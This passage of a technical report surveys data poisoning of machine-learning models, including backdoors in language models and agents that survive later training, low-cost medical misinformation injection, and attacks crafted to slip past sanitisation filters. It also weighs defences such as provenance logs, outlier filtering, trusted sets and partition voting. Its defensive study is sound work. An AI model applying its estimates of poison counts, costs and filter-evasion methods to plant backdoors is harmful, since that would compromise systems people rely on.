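The attack already worked almost every time at 5% poison (400 images), so quadrupling the amount could barely raise the success rate. Clean accuracy fell by at most 3.3 percentage points and usually by less than one.

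Khan and Abusaqer also tested label flipping, which gives randomly chosen images a wrong label without changing the images themselves. Accuracy fell further as the poisoning rate rose, at least for some classifiers. The accuracy of logistic regression on MNIST fell from 90.1% to 87.7% at a 5% rate, 85.9% at 10% and 83.0% at 20%. The random forest never lost more than 0.75 percentage points on either dataset.

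These results don't show whether the number of poisoned images or their share of the training set matters, because the set always had 8,000 images and the two rose together. The experiments also used a single random seed and no deep neural networks. Attacks can succeed with less than 5% of the data poisoned. *RPP* (2026), a paper on detecting poisoned samples, reports an attack success rate above 95% with 0.3% poisoned, when some classes had far fewer examples than others.

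### Attacks on general performance

The best evidence that the rate can matter comes from language models with deliberately worse training text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared poisoned models with clean ones of the same design and training length. They measured the damage on clean text:

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of the clean model) − 1

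The damage, Δ, roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ C · ε^a, where ε is the poisoning rate and C and a are numbers fitted to the results. If the clean data double but the amount of poison stays the same, ε halves and the damage falls by a factor of about 2^a, so the damage would halve if a = 1.

In the simplest theory, the exponent a is 2. A small amount of poison moves the parameters by a distance proportional to ε. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, like the bottom of a bowl, so this small move raises the loss in proportion to ε². The fitted values of a were not whole numbers. Halder and colleagues suggest this is because language data contain rare but influential examples, which the simple theory doesn't allow for.

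The factor of 2^a is an estimate that assumes a and C stay the same as a dataset grows around a fixed amount of poison. The researchers varied the rate rather than testing that case directly, and both a and C changed with model size and training time.

### What happens when the dataset doubles

The 13-billion-parameter model in the Souly study trained on 260 billion tokens. If its owner doubled the training data to 520 billion tokens and the attacker still needed 250 documents, the poisoning rate would fall from 0.00016% to 0.00008%, but the attack would be no harder.

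If the attack needed a fixed 0.1% of the data instead, the attacker would need 260 million poisoned tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. Doubling the dataset with clean data would raise this to 310,000 documents, which would provide some protection.

If an owner suspects a backdoor and has a clean reserve dataset, mixing the reserve into the suspect data would lower the poisoning rate but probably leave the backdoor working. The owner would do better to train on the reserve alone, or to find and remove the bad examples first.

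| Attack | What decides success as the dataset grows | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple backdoor in pre-training** | Number of poisoned examples | Souly and colleagues, with up to 260 billion tokens |
| **Backdoor in fine-tuning** | Number, for the behaviours tested | Souly and colleagues; Pallakonda and colleagues |
| **Raising the spam score of a word in ordinary use** | Share | Follows from the SpamBayes formula |
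| **Making a language model worse in general** | Probably share | Halder and colleagues varied the rate but did not test a growing dataset around fixed poison |
| **Backdoor or label flipping in image classifiers** | Not settled here | Khan and Abusaqer used one dataset size |
| **Changing a model's opinions or factual claims** | Not known | Published tests used set rates |

Attacks on opinions may behave more like the "escrow" example, because clean text already contains many statements about well-known companies and places, and these would compete with the attacker's version. This is a guess based on how the attacks work, and an experiment with several dataset sizes could test it.

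### Does later training remove the poison?

Before releasing a pre-trained language model, developers train it further on examples of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Many then use direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. If these stages removed the effects of poisoned data, attacks on pre-training would matter much less.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test this by poisoning models during pre-training. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, poisoned 0.1% of the data, and then put the models through both later stages. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect:

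- a trigger made the model produce gibberish, in some cases for every prompt;
- a trigger made it repeat text from its prompt, which might be confidential;
- without any trigger, it favoured a chosen product or a false factual claim.

The fourth attack, which used a trigger to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not persist. Poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones by the researchers' measure, although the trigger often made their answers incoherent.

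The gibberish attack also survived at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, or about a million tokens, which is the same order of magnitude as the 420,000 tokens in the later 250-document attack. However, Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same amount of data, so they could not tell whether the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned tokens or their share of the data.

In a small test, Souly and colleagues found the language-switching backdoor less persistent. Training models with this backdoor to answer German questions in English brought the attack success rate close to zero in Pythia. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples brought it below 30%. But this training directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a real developer would seldom know what that behaviour was. More pre-training on ordinary clean text weakened the backdoor only slowly.

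Poison in fine-tuning data can also lose its effect during later training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor worked more than 90% of the time after the attacker poisoned 2% of the fine-tuning data. Clean preference training then deactivated it in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The slanted comments that Graf and colleagues tested, described in the previous section, also lost most of their effect during instruction tuning.

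Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that a backdoor can survive later training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, they trained models with 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then used clean data to turn the models into command-line agents through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run the attacker's command.

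The researchers gave the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counted a success if it produced the command at least once, which gives higher figures than a single try would. When the trigger was a kind of text that can occur naturally in users' requests, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, had a success rate of 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The final rate was 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. With a rare string as the trigger, the largest model reached 10.5%.

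The wording of the poison mattered too. When the documents were written differently, the 92.7% fell to 3.2%. A single survival rate for "pre-training poison" would hide these differences.

Testing the model straight after pre-training would have missed most of the problem. Attack success was low at that point because the model had not yet learned the format of the requests it would receive. It rose after supervised fine-tuning, even though the fine-tuning data were clean. Ordinary benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning either. After pre-training, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

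The attack became much weaker at lower poisoning rates. Using the rare trigger and 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the data, Hu and colleagues got the model to produce the command on 1.4% of prompts. The attack used ten times as many documents as the gibberish backdoor needed and was much less reliable. This result comes from a single training run and one dataset size, so it doesn't show whether the number of documents needed would stay constant across dataset sizes.

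Hu and colleagues cite the 250-document study by Souly and colleagues as evidence that poison survives later training. Souly and colleagues did not claim this, and their own test suggested the opposite.

These experiments suggest that later training removes a planted behaviour more easily when it teaches the opposite behaviour. For instance, safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, but ordinary training doesn't include examples of an unknown trigger. This doesn't explain every result, and the models tested were much smaller than the largest commercial ones. A team can't assume that clean fine-tuning will repair a model pre-trained on poisoned data.

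### How many examples could one outsider contribute?

A team judging a dataset often asks what share of it comes from untrusted sources. For backdoors, it also needs to know how many examples one person or group could get in. A rough estimate for each source is

expected poisoned examples = attempts the attacker can make × chance that each one gets in

A small share of a large dataset can still contain many examples. An outsider could cheaply buy 0.01% of LAION-400M, for example, which is about 40,000 images. Carlini and colleagues used only 1,000 for each target in their test.

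Wikipedia is harder to judge. Zhang and colleagues multiplied its 4.3% share of a typical training corpus by the 6.5% figure from the previous section, and estimated that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of the corpus through Wikipedia alone. If 6.5% is instead treated as the chance that a single well-timed edit enters a snapshot, an attacker would need about 3,850 attempts to get 250 in. Editors would probably notice that many, especially if the edits contained gibberish, although an attacker could spread them over several accounts and snapshots.

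Fine-tuning datasets are usually smaller and come from fewer people. If 20 contractors each write 500 examples, each controls 5% of the 10,000-example dataset and could alone supply the 50 to 90 poisoned examples that were enough to backdoor GPT-3.5 Turbo. If the company hires more contractors and the dataset grows to 100,000 examples, each person's share falls to 0.5%, but each can still supply 500 examples.

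The count should include everything one attacker controls, which may be several accounts, websites or workers. It should also allow for imperfect filtering. If an attacker gets 25,000 documents into a crawl and a filter removes 99% of them, 250 remain. No published number is a safe limit, because an attack with 100 documents failed in one experiment while 15 examples were enough in another.

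## How should training data be chosen and checked before use?

Before training on a dataset, a team has to find out who could have written to each source, make sure nobody changes the files after they arrive, and look for poisoned data that was already in them.

### Choosing the sources

Comiter gives five questions to ask about any dataset. Could an adversary have manipulated the data? Did the adversary know that someone was collecting it? How did the team prepare it afterwards? What mistakes does it contain? Is anything missing or too rare?

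If an adversary could have shaped the data, the team should validate it and remove whatever is suspect. If someone could have interfered with how the data was prepared, the team may have to prepare it again or discard it. If there are gaps, the team needs to collect more data.

It makes sense to start with the checks that can rule out a whole source:

1. **Control.** List everyone who can alter the recorded object, write to the source or label the examples, and estimate how many examples each could contribute. If a likely attacker controls the source, drop it or find a second one that the attacker doesn't control.
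2. **Awareness.** Find out whether those people could know about the collection and its timing, which would make a deliberate attack easier.
3. **Preparation.** Record the state of the files on arrival, and compare them again after each step, such as cropping or labelling.
4. **Mistakes.** Screen the contents. Many errors come from human slips or failed sensors, so a bad example does not prove that there was an attack.
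5. **Gaps.** Count the examples of each class and condition last, because screening deletes examples and may delete unusual ones first.

Comiter also recommends that owners of critical systems keep their training data private by default, since an attacker who has the data can design attacks more easily. This goes against the open-data policies of much of the US government, which exist partly because good datasets are expensive to collect. Secrecy also has limits, because a country can build a dataset much like its enemy's by recording the radar signatures of its own aircraft.

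For web data, the NSA suggests trusting an image and caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. An attacker would then need to control many sites, but the rule also excludes good material that appears only once.

### Hashes, signatures and provenance records

Hashes, signatures and logs show whether anyone has changed a dataset since a given moment.

SHA-256, a common way to compute a file's hash, produces a 64-character code. The code for the text "hello" starts with 2cf24dba, while the code for "Hello" starts with 185f8db3. Nobody has published two different files with the same SHA-256 code, so a file whose code still matches is almost certainly unchanged. To cover a whole dataset, a team hashes every file, puts the codes in a list, and hashes the list. Changing a single label changes the code of its file, which changes the list and therefore the final code.

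An intruder who can edit the files can often edit the list too and compute a new final code. A digital signature guards against this. The team keeps a private key away from the storage system, uses it to compute a signature from the final code, and gives everyone the matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the code, but making a valid signature for a different code requires the private key.

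An intruder could replace the current dataset with an older version that the team also signed, undoing every correction made since. Signatures alone don't stop this, but an append-only log guards against it by recording each version in order. Each entry contains the change, the signature of the person who made it, the new hash of the dataset and the hash of the previous entry. If someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. To hide the change, the intruder would have to rewrite every later entry, and even then it would show if another organisation had kept a copy of the latest hash. The log only exposes tampering if someone checks it. The NSA, which recommends these records, advises teams to verify the database before each training run and to abort the run if the check fails.

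Hashes, signatures and logs don't show that the data were clean when the team signed them. If an attacker buys an expired domain and replaces its images before the team downloads them, the team will hash, sign and log the attacker's images, and every later check will pass. Similarly, content credentials, which are signed records of a media file's origin and edits, help to show who made a picture but not whether what it shows is true.

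When someone finds a bad example, a provenance record shows which other examples came from the same source or were handled by the same people, so the team can remove them together instead of searching the whole dataset.

### Removing outliers

If poison was already in the data on arrival, the team has to look for it in the contents. The oldest approach is to remove examples that look unusual. A filter gives each example a score, s(x, y), where x is the example and y its label, and keeps the example only if

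s(x, y) < τ_y

The team sets the threshold τ_y so that the filter discards a chosen share of each class, such as the most unusual 5%. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five ways to compute the score:

- the distance from the average example of the same class;
- the same distance, measured only along the line that joins the averages of the two classes;
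- the loss on the example of a model trained on all the data;
- the part of the example that doesn't fit the main patterns of variation in the dataset;
- the distance to the example's fifth-nearest neighbour.

Each filter must learn what is normal from a dataset that already contains the poisoned examples. Even so, the filters stopped every existing attack that Koh and colleagues tried, because the attacks' designers had not planned for filters. Such filters would probably also catch the dictionary emails from the spam experiments, since each contained far more words than a normal message.

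Koh and colleagues then designed three attacks to get past the filters. To pass the nearest-neighbour test, they put many poisoned points in almost the same place. If six points are nearly identical, each has five close neighbours, however far the group is from everything else. For filters based on averages, they searched for the most harmful points that the thresholds would allow. For the loss filter, they first chose "decoy" parameters, which fit the training data well but make many errors on the test data. They then looked for poison that would lead training to those parameters. The resulting model has a low loss on the poison.

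The attacks added 3% poisoned data and raised the error of a linear classifier from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam collection and from 12% to 29% on a set of film reviews, even with the filters in place. The attacker in these experiments had advantages that a real one might lack, including access to the clean training data and the test set, and knowledge of the training procedure. The models were linear and the aim was to lower overall accuracy, so the figures don't apply to backdoors in neural networks. Some of the poisoned data might also have looked odd to a person. The experiments show that a filter's success against older attacks is a poor guide to how well it will work against an attacker who knows about it.

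### Why most flagged examples may be clean

Poison can be so rare that even an accurate filter mostly flags clean data. Suppose a dataset of 1,000,000 items contains 250 poisoned ones, and a filter catches 95% of the poison and wrongly flags 1% of the clean items. The share of flagged items that are really poisoned is

(0.95 × 250) ÷ (0.95 × 250 + 0.01 × 999,750) = 237.5 ÷ 10,235 ≈ 2.3%

The filter flags about 10,235 items, of which about 9,998 are clean. It misses 12 or 13 poisoned ones.

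The harm from false flags depends on how the team handles flagged items. If it deletes them all, it loses about 1% of its data. That may do little harm, but it could do much more if the clean items lost are mostly rare cases, such as road signs in snow. If analysts spend one minute on each flagged item, the review will take about 170 hours. If the team treats every flag as evidence against the contributor, it will wrongly do so for about 42 clean items for each poisoned one.

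Twelve or 13 missed items may be too few for a backdoor, but an attacker who expects the filter can insert more. The 95% is also an average over tested attacks. Poisoned items made with the same method tend to resemble each other, so the filter may miss nearly all the items made with a new method, and running it again would not help.

### Comparing examples with verified ones

A team can do better if it already has a few examples that it knows to be clean or poisoned. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, started with 22 verified images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. Twenty were clean, two from each class, and two were poisoned.

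Their method first uses a neural network to turn every image into a list of 256 numbers. They trained this network on a different collection, CIFAR-100, so that images of the same kind of object get similar lists. For each unverified image *i*, the method then computes a poison score from its similarity to each verified image *j*:

score(i) = Σ_j exp(τ · sim(i, j)) · g_j ÷ Σ_j exp(τ · sim(i, j))

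Here g_j is 1 if the verified image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and τ is now a scaling factor that sets how much more the most similar images count. The score is a weighted share of poisoned images among the verified ones, and the method removes any image that scores 0.5 or more. The method doesn't adjust any parameters to the 22 images, so it can't overfit to them.

Han and colleagues tested three clean-label attacks designed to make a model misclassify one particular image, each at three strengths and with 500 poisoned images. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in 15% to 100% of trials. With SAGE, they succeeded in at most 5%, or one trial in 20. SAGE found more than 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average, while removing 1.5% to 2.0% of the dataset. Between 35% and 51% of the images it removed were clean. EPIC, a method that uses no verified examples, matched SAGE's 5% in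 one setting but removed about 20,000 images, while SAGE removed about 900.

SAGE was less effective against four clean-label backdoors. Attack success fell from around 90% to between 13% and 46%, which would still leave a usable backdoor. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, SAGE found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, though attack success fell from 30% to 10%.

The share of false alarms looks low partly because poison made up 1% of the CIFAR-10 dataset. According to the published counts, SAGE wrongly removed between 0.55% and 1.02% of the clean images. At the same error rates, a dataset with 250 poisoned items in a million would produce 5,500 to 10,200 false alarms, and only 2% to 4% of the flagged items would be poisoned.

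#### Where the verified examples come from

Han and colleagues found that how the verified clean images are spread across classes matters more than how many there are. When they chose the verified images at random instead of balancing the classes, the number of clean images wrongly removed rose from about 200 to between 1,500 and 2,200. The figure of 200 doesn't match their main results, which imply 270 to 505 wrong removals with a balanced set, but the increase is large either way.

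SAGE's harder requirement is two confirmed poisoned images. If 1% of a dataset is poisoned, someone has to inspect about 200 random images to come across two. If 250 images in a million are poisoned, they have to inspect about 8,000. They also have to recognise the poisoned images when they see them. SAGE therefore suits a team that has already found some of the poisoned images in an attack and wants to find the rest.

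It also assumes that the undiscovered poison resembles the poison already found. Han and colleagues point out that an attacker could make the poisoned images more varied, though this would probably make them less effective. They did not test this, or what happens if a poisoned image gets into the verified clean set.

#### Measuring influence

Other methods estimate how much each training example affects the model. In the simplest version,

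influence(i) = Loss(trusted data; model trained without i) − Loss(trusted data; model trained with i)

A negative value means that the model does better without the example. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) report in *META-SIFT* that the best methods for finding mislabelled data search for the group of examples whose removal gives the highest accuracy on a clean validation set.

Measuring how each training example affects a model's performance on clean data should work well for detecting label flipping, which lowers accuracy. It is less promising for backdoors, which barely affect the loss on clean data. Removing one of 250 poisoned examples also changes little, because the model still learns the same behaviour from the other 249.

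### Comparing two models

In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) proved that some attacks can't avoid detection. Their Conformal Separability Test needs two models, one trained on data known to be clean and one on suspect data. It flags an input if the two models have no plausible label in common.

For each model and each possible label, the test computes a p-value, which is the share of reference examples that fit their own labels no better than the input fits this one. A low value means that the label is implausible. The test then computes

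p(x) = the maximum, over all labels y, of min[ p_clean(x, y), p_suspect(x, y) ]

and flags the input if p(x) is at or below a threshold ε, such as 0.05. Take a hypothetical picture of a stop sign with an attacker's sticker on it. The clean model gives "stop" a p-value of 0.60 and "speed limit" 0.01, while the suspect model gives them 0.02 and 0.80. The smaller values are 0.02 and 0.01, so p(x) is 0.02 and the test flags the picture.

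Esfandiari and colleagues call an attack effective if it makes the attacker's label the only plausible one under the suspect model, while that label is implausible under the clean model. Such an attack must trigger the test, because the two models have no plausible label in common. If the two datasets are unpoisoned, independent samples in which the order of the examples doesn't matter, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 − (1 − ε)², or 9.75% for ε = 0.05.

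The guarantee makes no assumption about how the attacker chose the poison, and few other defences have such a guarantee. But much of it follows from the definition of "effective", and an attack can do harm without meeting that definition, as the results at the lowest poisoning rates show. Esfandiari and colleagues put a small patch on randomly chosen images from CIFAR-10 and from GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. They then measured the test's errors on 500 poisoned and 500 clean images that the models had not seen. The table gives the results for ε = 0.05 in per cent.

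| Images | Poisoning rate | Attack success | Poisoned images missed | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | 0.002 | 69.0 | 48.0 | 0.4 |
| | 0.01 | 97.6 | 6.4 | 0.0 |
| | 0.1 | 99.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| | 1 | 100 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| **GTSRB** | 0.002 | 1.5 | 99.7 | 0.2 |
| | 0.01 | 87.8 | 27.5 | 0.2 |
| | 0.1 | 99.6 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| | 1 | 100 | 1.7 | 0.0 |

In the first row, the attack failed on 31% of images, but the test missed 48%. If the two measurements are comparable, at least 17 in every 100 poisoned images both fooled the model and passed the test. The test did much better when the attack worked nearly every time.

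Esfandiari and colleagues also tried Witches' Brew, a clean-label attack that makes tiny changes to some training images so that the model misclassifies a different, unaltered image. Across 100 pairs of models, the attack succeeded 35% of the time. The test missed 9% and raised false alarms on 3%.

The test's main practical limit is that it needs clean data. In these experiments the clean set was the complete training set before poisoning, and an owner who has that can train on it directly. The test is more useful when a team adds new data to a dataset it has already checked and wants to know whether the source has been compromised since then. Nobody yet knows how small the clean set can be. The formal results cover classifiers with a fixed list of labels and attacks that modify existing examples, but not attacks that add genuine, correctly labelled examples to create a misleading pattern.

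### Building a trusted set

Many of these methods depend on a trusted set, a small collection that somebody has verified. Zeng and colleagues measured what happens when that verification fails by adding some poisoned or mislabelled examples to the trusted sets of five defences.

| Defence | Bad examples in the trusted set | Result with a clean set | Result with a contaminated set |
|---|---|---|---|
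| **Frequency Detector**, which finds poisoned images | 1 of 100 | 99.95% of poison caught | 3.11% caught |
| **MNTD**, which identifies backdoored models | 10 of 1,000 | Score of 99.92%, where guessing gives 50% | 62.78% |
| **I-BAU**, which removes backdoors | 8 of 1,000 | 12.58% attack success | 81.82% |
| **Neural Cleanse**, which removes backdoors | 30 of 1,000 | 18.83% attack success | 62.67% |
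| **MW-Net**, which trains despite wrong labels | 20 of 100 | 91.18% accuracy | 81.84% |

Zeng and colleagues summarise these results as a dramatic decline with less than 1% of the trusted set poisoned, and Han and colleagues repeat the claim. However, only I-BAU's trusted set was less than 1% poisoned. The figure was 3% for Neural Cleanse and 20% for MW-Net, so some defences tolerate more contamination than the summary suggests. Still, one poisoned image in 100 was enough to make the Frequency Detector useless.

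A team that can't collect data from a trusted source might pick examples at random from the unverified pool. If a share *p* of the pool is poisoned, the chance that *m* random examples are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*m*. With 250 poisoned examples in a million, a random set of 1,000 has a 78% chance of being clean. If 1% of the pool is poisoned, that chance falls to about 1 in 23,000, and even a set of 100 has only a 37% chance. Random choice is therefore reasonable against a small attack, but the team usually doesn't know how big the attack was.

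#### Human inspection

Zeng and colleagues tested how well people can find poisoned examples by checking training data. People were good at spotting poison with wrong labels, and much better than automated filters, though they still missed some. When the attacker had changed only the image and left a correct label, people did hardly better than random selection. According to Han and colleagues, the study used 48 professional annotators and 16 attacks, and the annotators missed over 86% of this kind of poison. The changes to such images are too small to see, so more time or more annotators might not help much.

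Existing automated filters were not reliable either, and some did worse than random selection. With a backdoor attack called Narcissus, 90% of randomly selected images were clean, while one filter that looked for the most typical images picked only poisoned ones. Narcissus pushes images strongly towards the target class, which may be why the poisoned images looked typical.

#### Sifting out a clean subset

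Zeng and colleagues' own method, Meta-Sift, relies on the idea that a model trained only on clean data will do badly on poisoned data. It looks for the subset C of the dataset D that solves another nested problem:

choose C to maximise Loss(D without C; w*), where w* minimises Loss(C; w)

There are far too many possible subsets to try them all, so Meta-Sift gives each example a weight that places it between the two groups and adjusts the weights gradually. It repeats this on slightly altered copies of the data, combines the results, and keeps the examples that look cleanest overall. It can be very selective because a trusted set may need less than 1% of the dataset.

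Zeng and colleagues report that Meta-Sift could select sets with no poison in them across four datasets and twelve attack settings. Defences that used these sets worked about as well as those that used randomly chosen clean data, or better. These results are strong, but they depend on poisoned data differing from clean data in a way that raises the loss, and an attacker who knows the method could try to reduce that difference.

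Meta-Sift is also much better at finding some clean examples than at finding all the poisoned ones, a task Zeng and colleagues did not design it for. When Han and colleagues used its ranking in reverse to discard the 1,000 most suspicious images in CIFAR-10, they removed at most 105 of the 500 poisoned images on average.

Where possible, a team should judge data more by where it came from than by how it looks. It can take its own photographs, or match examples against originals from before the attacker had access, and then use sifting or inspection as a second check. Han and colleagues' results suggest that the data should cover every class, even if that leaves only a few examples of each.

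### Voting among models trained on separate parts

A team can also limit the effect of poisoned data without finding it. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into parts that don't overlap, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. Each example an attacker inserts falls in only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) describes the procedure. A hash function assigns each labelled example to one of *k* parts, numbered 0 to *k* − 1. The assignment depends only on the example itself, so adding one example doesn't move any others. Each of the *k* models then votes on a new input, and the label with the most votes wins. If there is a tie, the tied label that comes first in a fixed order wins.

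Suppose 50 models vote 38 to 12 for "stop sign" over "speed limit". In the worst case, each inserted example moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up and cuts the lead by two. After 12 insertions the vote is 26 to 24, so "stop sign" still wins, however cleverly the attacker chose the examples. A thirteenth could tie the vote at 25 to 25, and the tie rule would decide the result. Editing an existing example can change two votes, because the edited version may land in a different part of the data from the original, so the same vote is safe against any six edits.

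The guarantee applies to one input at a time, and a closer vote gives less protection. For at least half of the test images, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the result against more than 500 inserted training images on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10.

The guarantee also covers backdoors if the trigger can't fool the models without poisoned training data, a condition stated in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023). The guarantee keeps poisoned data from changing the vote, so it doesn't help if clean models would already get the input wrong.

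#### What voting costs

If 50,000 images are split among 50 models, each trains on about 1,000, and a model trained on 1,000 images is usually much less accurate than one trained on all of them. Voting recovers some of the lost accuracy but seldom all of it. Training the 50 models may take about as much computing as training one on all the data, but the owner then has to store all 50 and run them for every input.

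Protecting against more insertions requires more models. Even if every model agrees, 250 insertions can change 250 votes, so the owner needs at least 501 models to be sure of the result. Splitting the 260 billion tokens used for the largest model in the 250-document study into 501 parts would leave about 519 million tokens for each. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, compared with 13 billion for the original. The method was also designed for classifiers, and it isn't obvious how hundreds of models should vote on a long piece of text.

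*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets a better guarantee from the same data by using each part to train several models. But such improvements may have a limit. According to the *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, if a learner needs *n* clean examples to predict accurately, a training set of *N* examples can tolerate a number of poisoned ones roughly proportional to *N*/*n*. If that is right, partition voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that its models learn from as few examples as possible. The conjecture would also help explain the gap between MNIST and CIFAR-10, since recognising digits takes fewer examples than recognising photographs of animals and vehicles.

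The guarantee covers a limited number of examples, but one attacker may control many of them. With the 20 contractors in the previous section's example, the hash function would spread each person's work over all the parts, so one dishonest contractor could affect every model. The team could instead put all of a contractor's examples in the same part. The guarantee would then apply to contractors. If 20 models voted 15 to 5, any four contractors could be dishonest without changing the result. This works only if the team knows who wrote each example, because someone with several accounts could affect several models.

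## How should validation and test data be kept trustworthy?

A team measures performance on held-out examples to set the threshold of the filter that screens its training data, compare the models it trains, and decide whether the best one is good enough to use. An attacker who can alter those examples can therefore undo careful work on the training set, and one who can read them learns which problems the team's tests will detect.

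### How bad held-out data mislead a team

Suppose a team is choosing between two road-sign classifiers. It trained model A on last year's photographs and model B on a larger collection, in which an attacker had put stickers on some stop signs and labelled them "speed limit". The team takes 1,000 validation images from the larger collection, and 20 of them are the attacker's.

Model A classifies 902 of the 980 untampered images correctly, and model B classifies 897 correctly. On the other 20, A outputs "stop", which the scoring program marks as wrong, while B outputs the attacker's answer, which is marked as right. A scores 90.2% overall and B scores 91.7%, so the team picks B, the model with the backdoor.

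If the test images come from the same collection, B will score about 91.7% again. The team will probably take the matching scores as confirmation, even though the same bad labels produced both. Clean validation data would have put A ahead, by 92.0% to 91.5%, but would not have revealed B's backdoor.

Poisoned validation data can also spoil a content filter. Suppose the team believes its 1,000 validation examples are clean and sets the filter's threshold to discard the most unusual 1% of them. If 20 of the examples are poisoned and look more unusual than the rest, the threshold falls in the middle of the poisoned group. The filter then lets through about half of the similar poison in the training set. It also discards hardly any clean data, so it looks very accurate.

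Leaked test data inflate scores, as they did for the mail filter in the first section. If a model would normally get a share *a* of the questions right, but has memorised the answers to a share ℓ of the test, it will score

observed score = a + ℓ · (1 − a)

A model that is 76% accurate on new data but has memorised a quarter of the test set scores 82% on the test, higher than a model that has memorised none of it and is 80% accurate. Leaked test data also lets an attacker see which cases the team checks. If every stop sign in the test set appears in daylight, the attacker can plant a backdoor that works only at night.

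### The medical misinformation study

Poisoning does not always show up in ordinary test scores, even when nobody has tampered with the test data. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a large text dataset that many developers have used to train language models.

The researchers chose 20 topics in each of three fields, which TechSpot lists as general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. They attacked some topics and kept others as controls. GPT-3.5 wrote the misinformation in articles averaging 600 tokens. According to the study's supplement, 50,000 of these articles cost less than $100.

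The researchers then trained seven models with 1.3 billion parameters on 31.4 billion tokens each. One was trained on clean data, and in the data for the other six, false articles about one of the three fields made up 0.5% or 1% of the tokens. These percentages are shares of all the training text, since the supplement gives an average of 5,242 or 10,484 false tokens in each batch of 1,048,576. TechSpot incorrectly describes them as shares of the relevant medical information.

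The researchers measured harm by having each model continue a short opening, such as the name of a condition followed by "treatment" or "risks". People then read hundreds of the results. The poisoned models produced more harmful text about the attacked topics and, as TechSpot reports, about other medical subjects.

#### One token in 100,000

The researchers also tried much lower rates and trained larger, 4-billion-parameter models on about 105 billion tokens. The lowest rate that significantly increased harm was 0.001%. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes the study as reporting that replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with vaccine misinformation raised harmful content by 4.8%. Generating the 2,000 articles used in the attack cost $5. The quoted 4.8% could be a rise in percentage points or a relative rise, which would be a smaller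 effect.

Alber and colleagues estimated that poisoning 0.001% of the training data for the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2, which trained on 2 trillion tokens, would need 40,000 articles and cost under $100. Nobody has shown whether misinformation needs a fixed share of the data or a roughly fixed number of documents, as simple backdoors do, so an attack could need far fewer articles. The researchers did not attack LLaMA 2 itself. The supplement shows that they trained their own models and used GPT-4 only as a tool, although NYU Langone, the hospital system that publicised the work, says that they injected misinformation into GPT-4 and LLaMA 2.

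#### Why the benchmarks missed it

The poisoned models did about as well as the clean ones on all five medical benchmarks: MedQA, PubMedQA, MedMCQA and two medical subjects from MMLU, a broader test. Together, the benchmarks contain about 6,500 questions, mostly from professional or entrance exams.

The benchmarks used multiple-choice questions from all over medicine, while the human reviewers read free text, including text on the attacked topics. If 1% of a benchmark's questions concerned those topics, and poisoning cut accuracy on them from 40% to zero, the overall score would fall by only 0.4 percentage points. Each MMLU subject had about 270 questions, which gives a margin of error of five or six points either way. Small models may also have been guessing on many of the questions, which would leave little knowledge for the poison to damage.

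The same can happen with commercial models. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) found that GPT-4o fine-tuned on poisoned data scored close to clean versions on three of these benchmarks. Hu and colleagues' poisoned command-line agents, described earlier, also passed ordinary benchmarks.

#### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues proposed checking what a model writes against a knowledge graph, a database of facts in the form "concept, relationship, concept". Theirs held 416,302 facts about 21,706 medical concepts. The supplement describes how the check works:

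1. GPT-4 extracts the medical claims from a passage and puts each one in the same three-part form.
2. A smaller model matches the terms to the closest ones in the graph, so that "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma".
3. The program looks for the claim in the graph and treats it as false if it isn't there.
4. If the original claim was negative, the program reverses the result. "Aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" therefore counts as true, because the graph has no entry saying that it does.

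The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. Its F1 score, which combines those two figures, was 85.7%. But it raised many false alarms. Together with the published accuracy of 78.1%, these figures imply that about 715 of every 1,000 passages tested were harmful and 285 were harmless. The check caught about 657 of the harmful passages and wrongly flagged about 161 of the harmless ones, or 56%.

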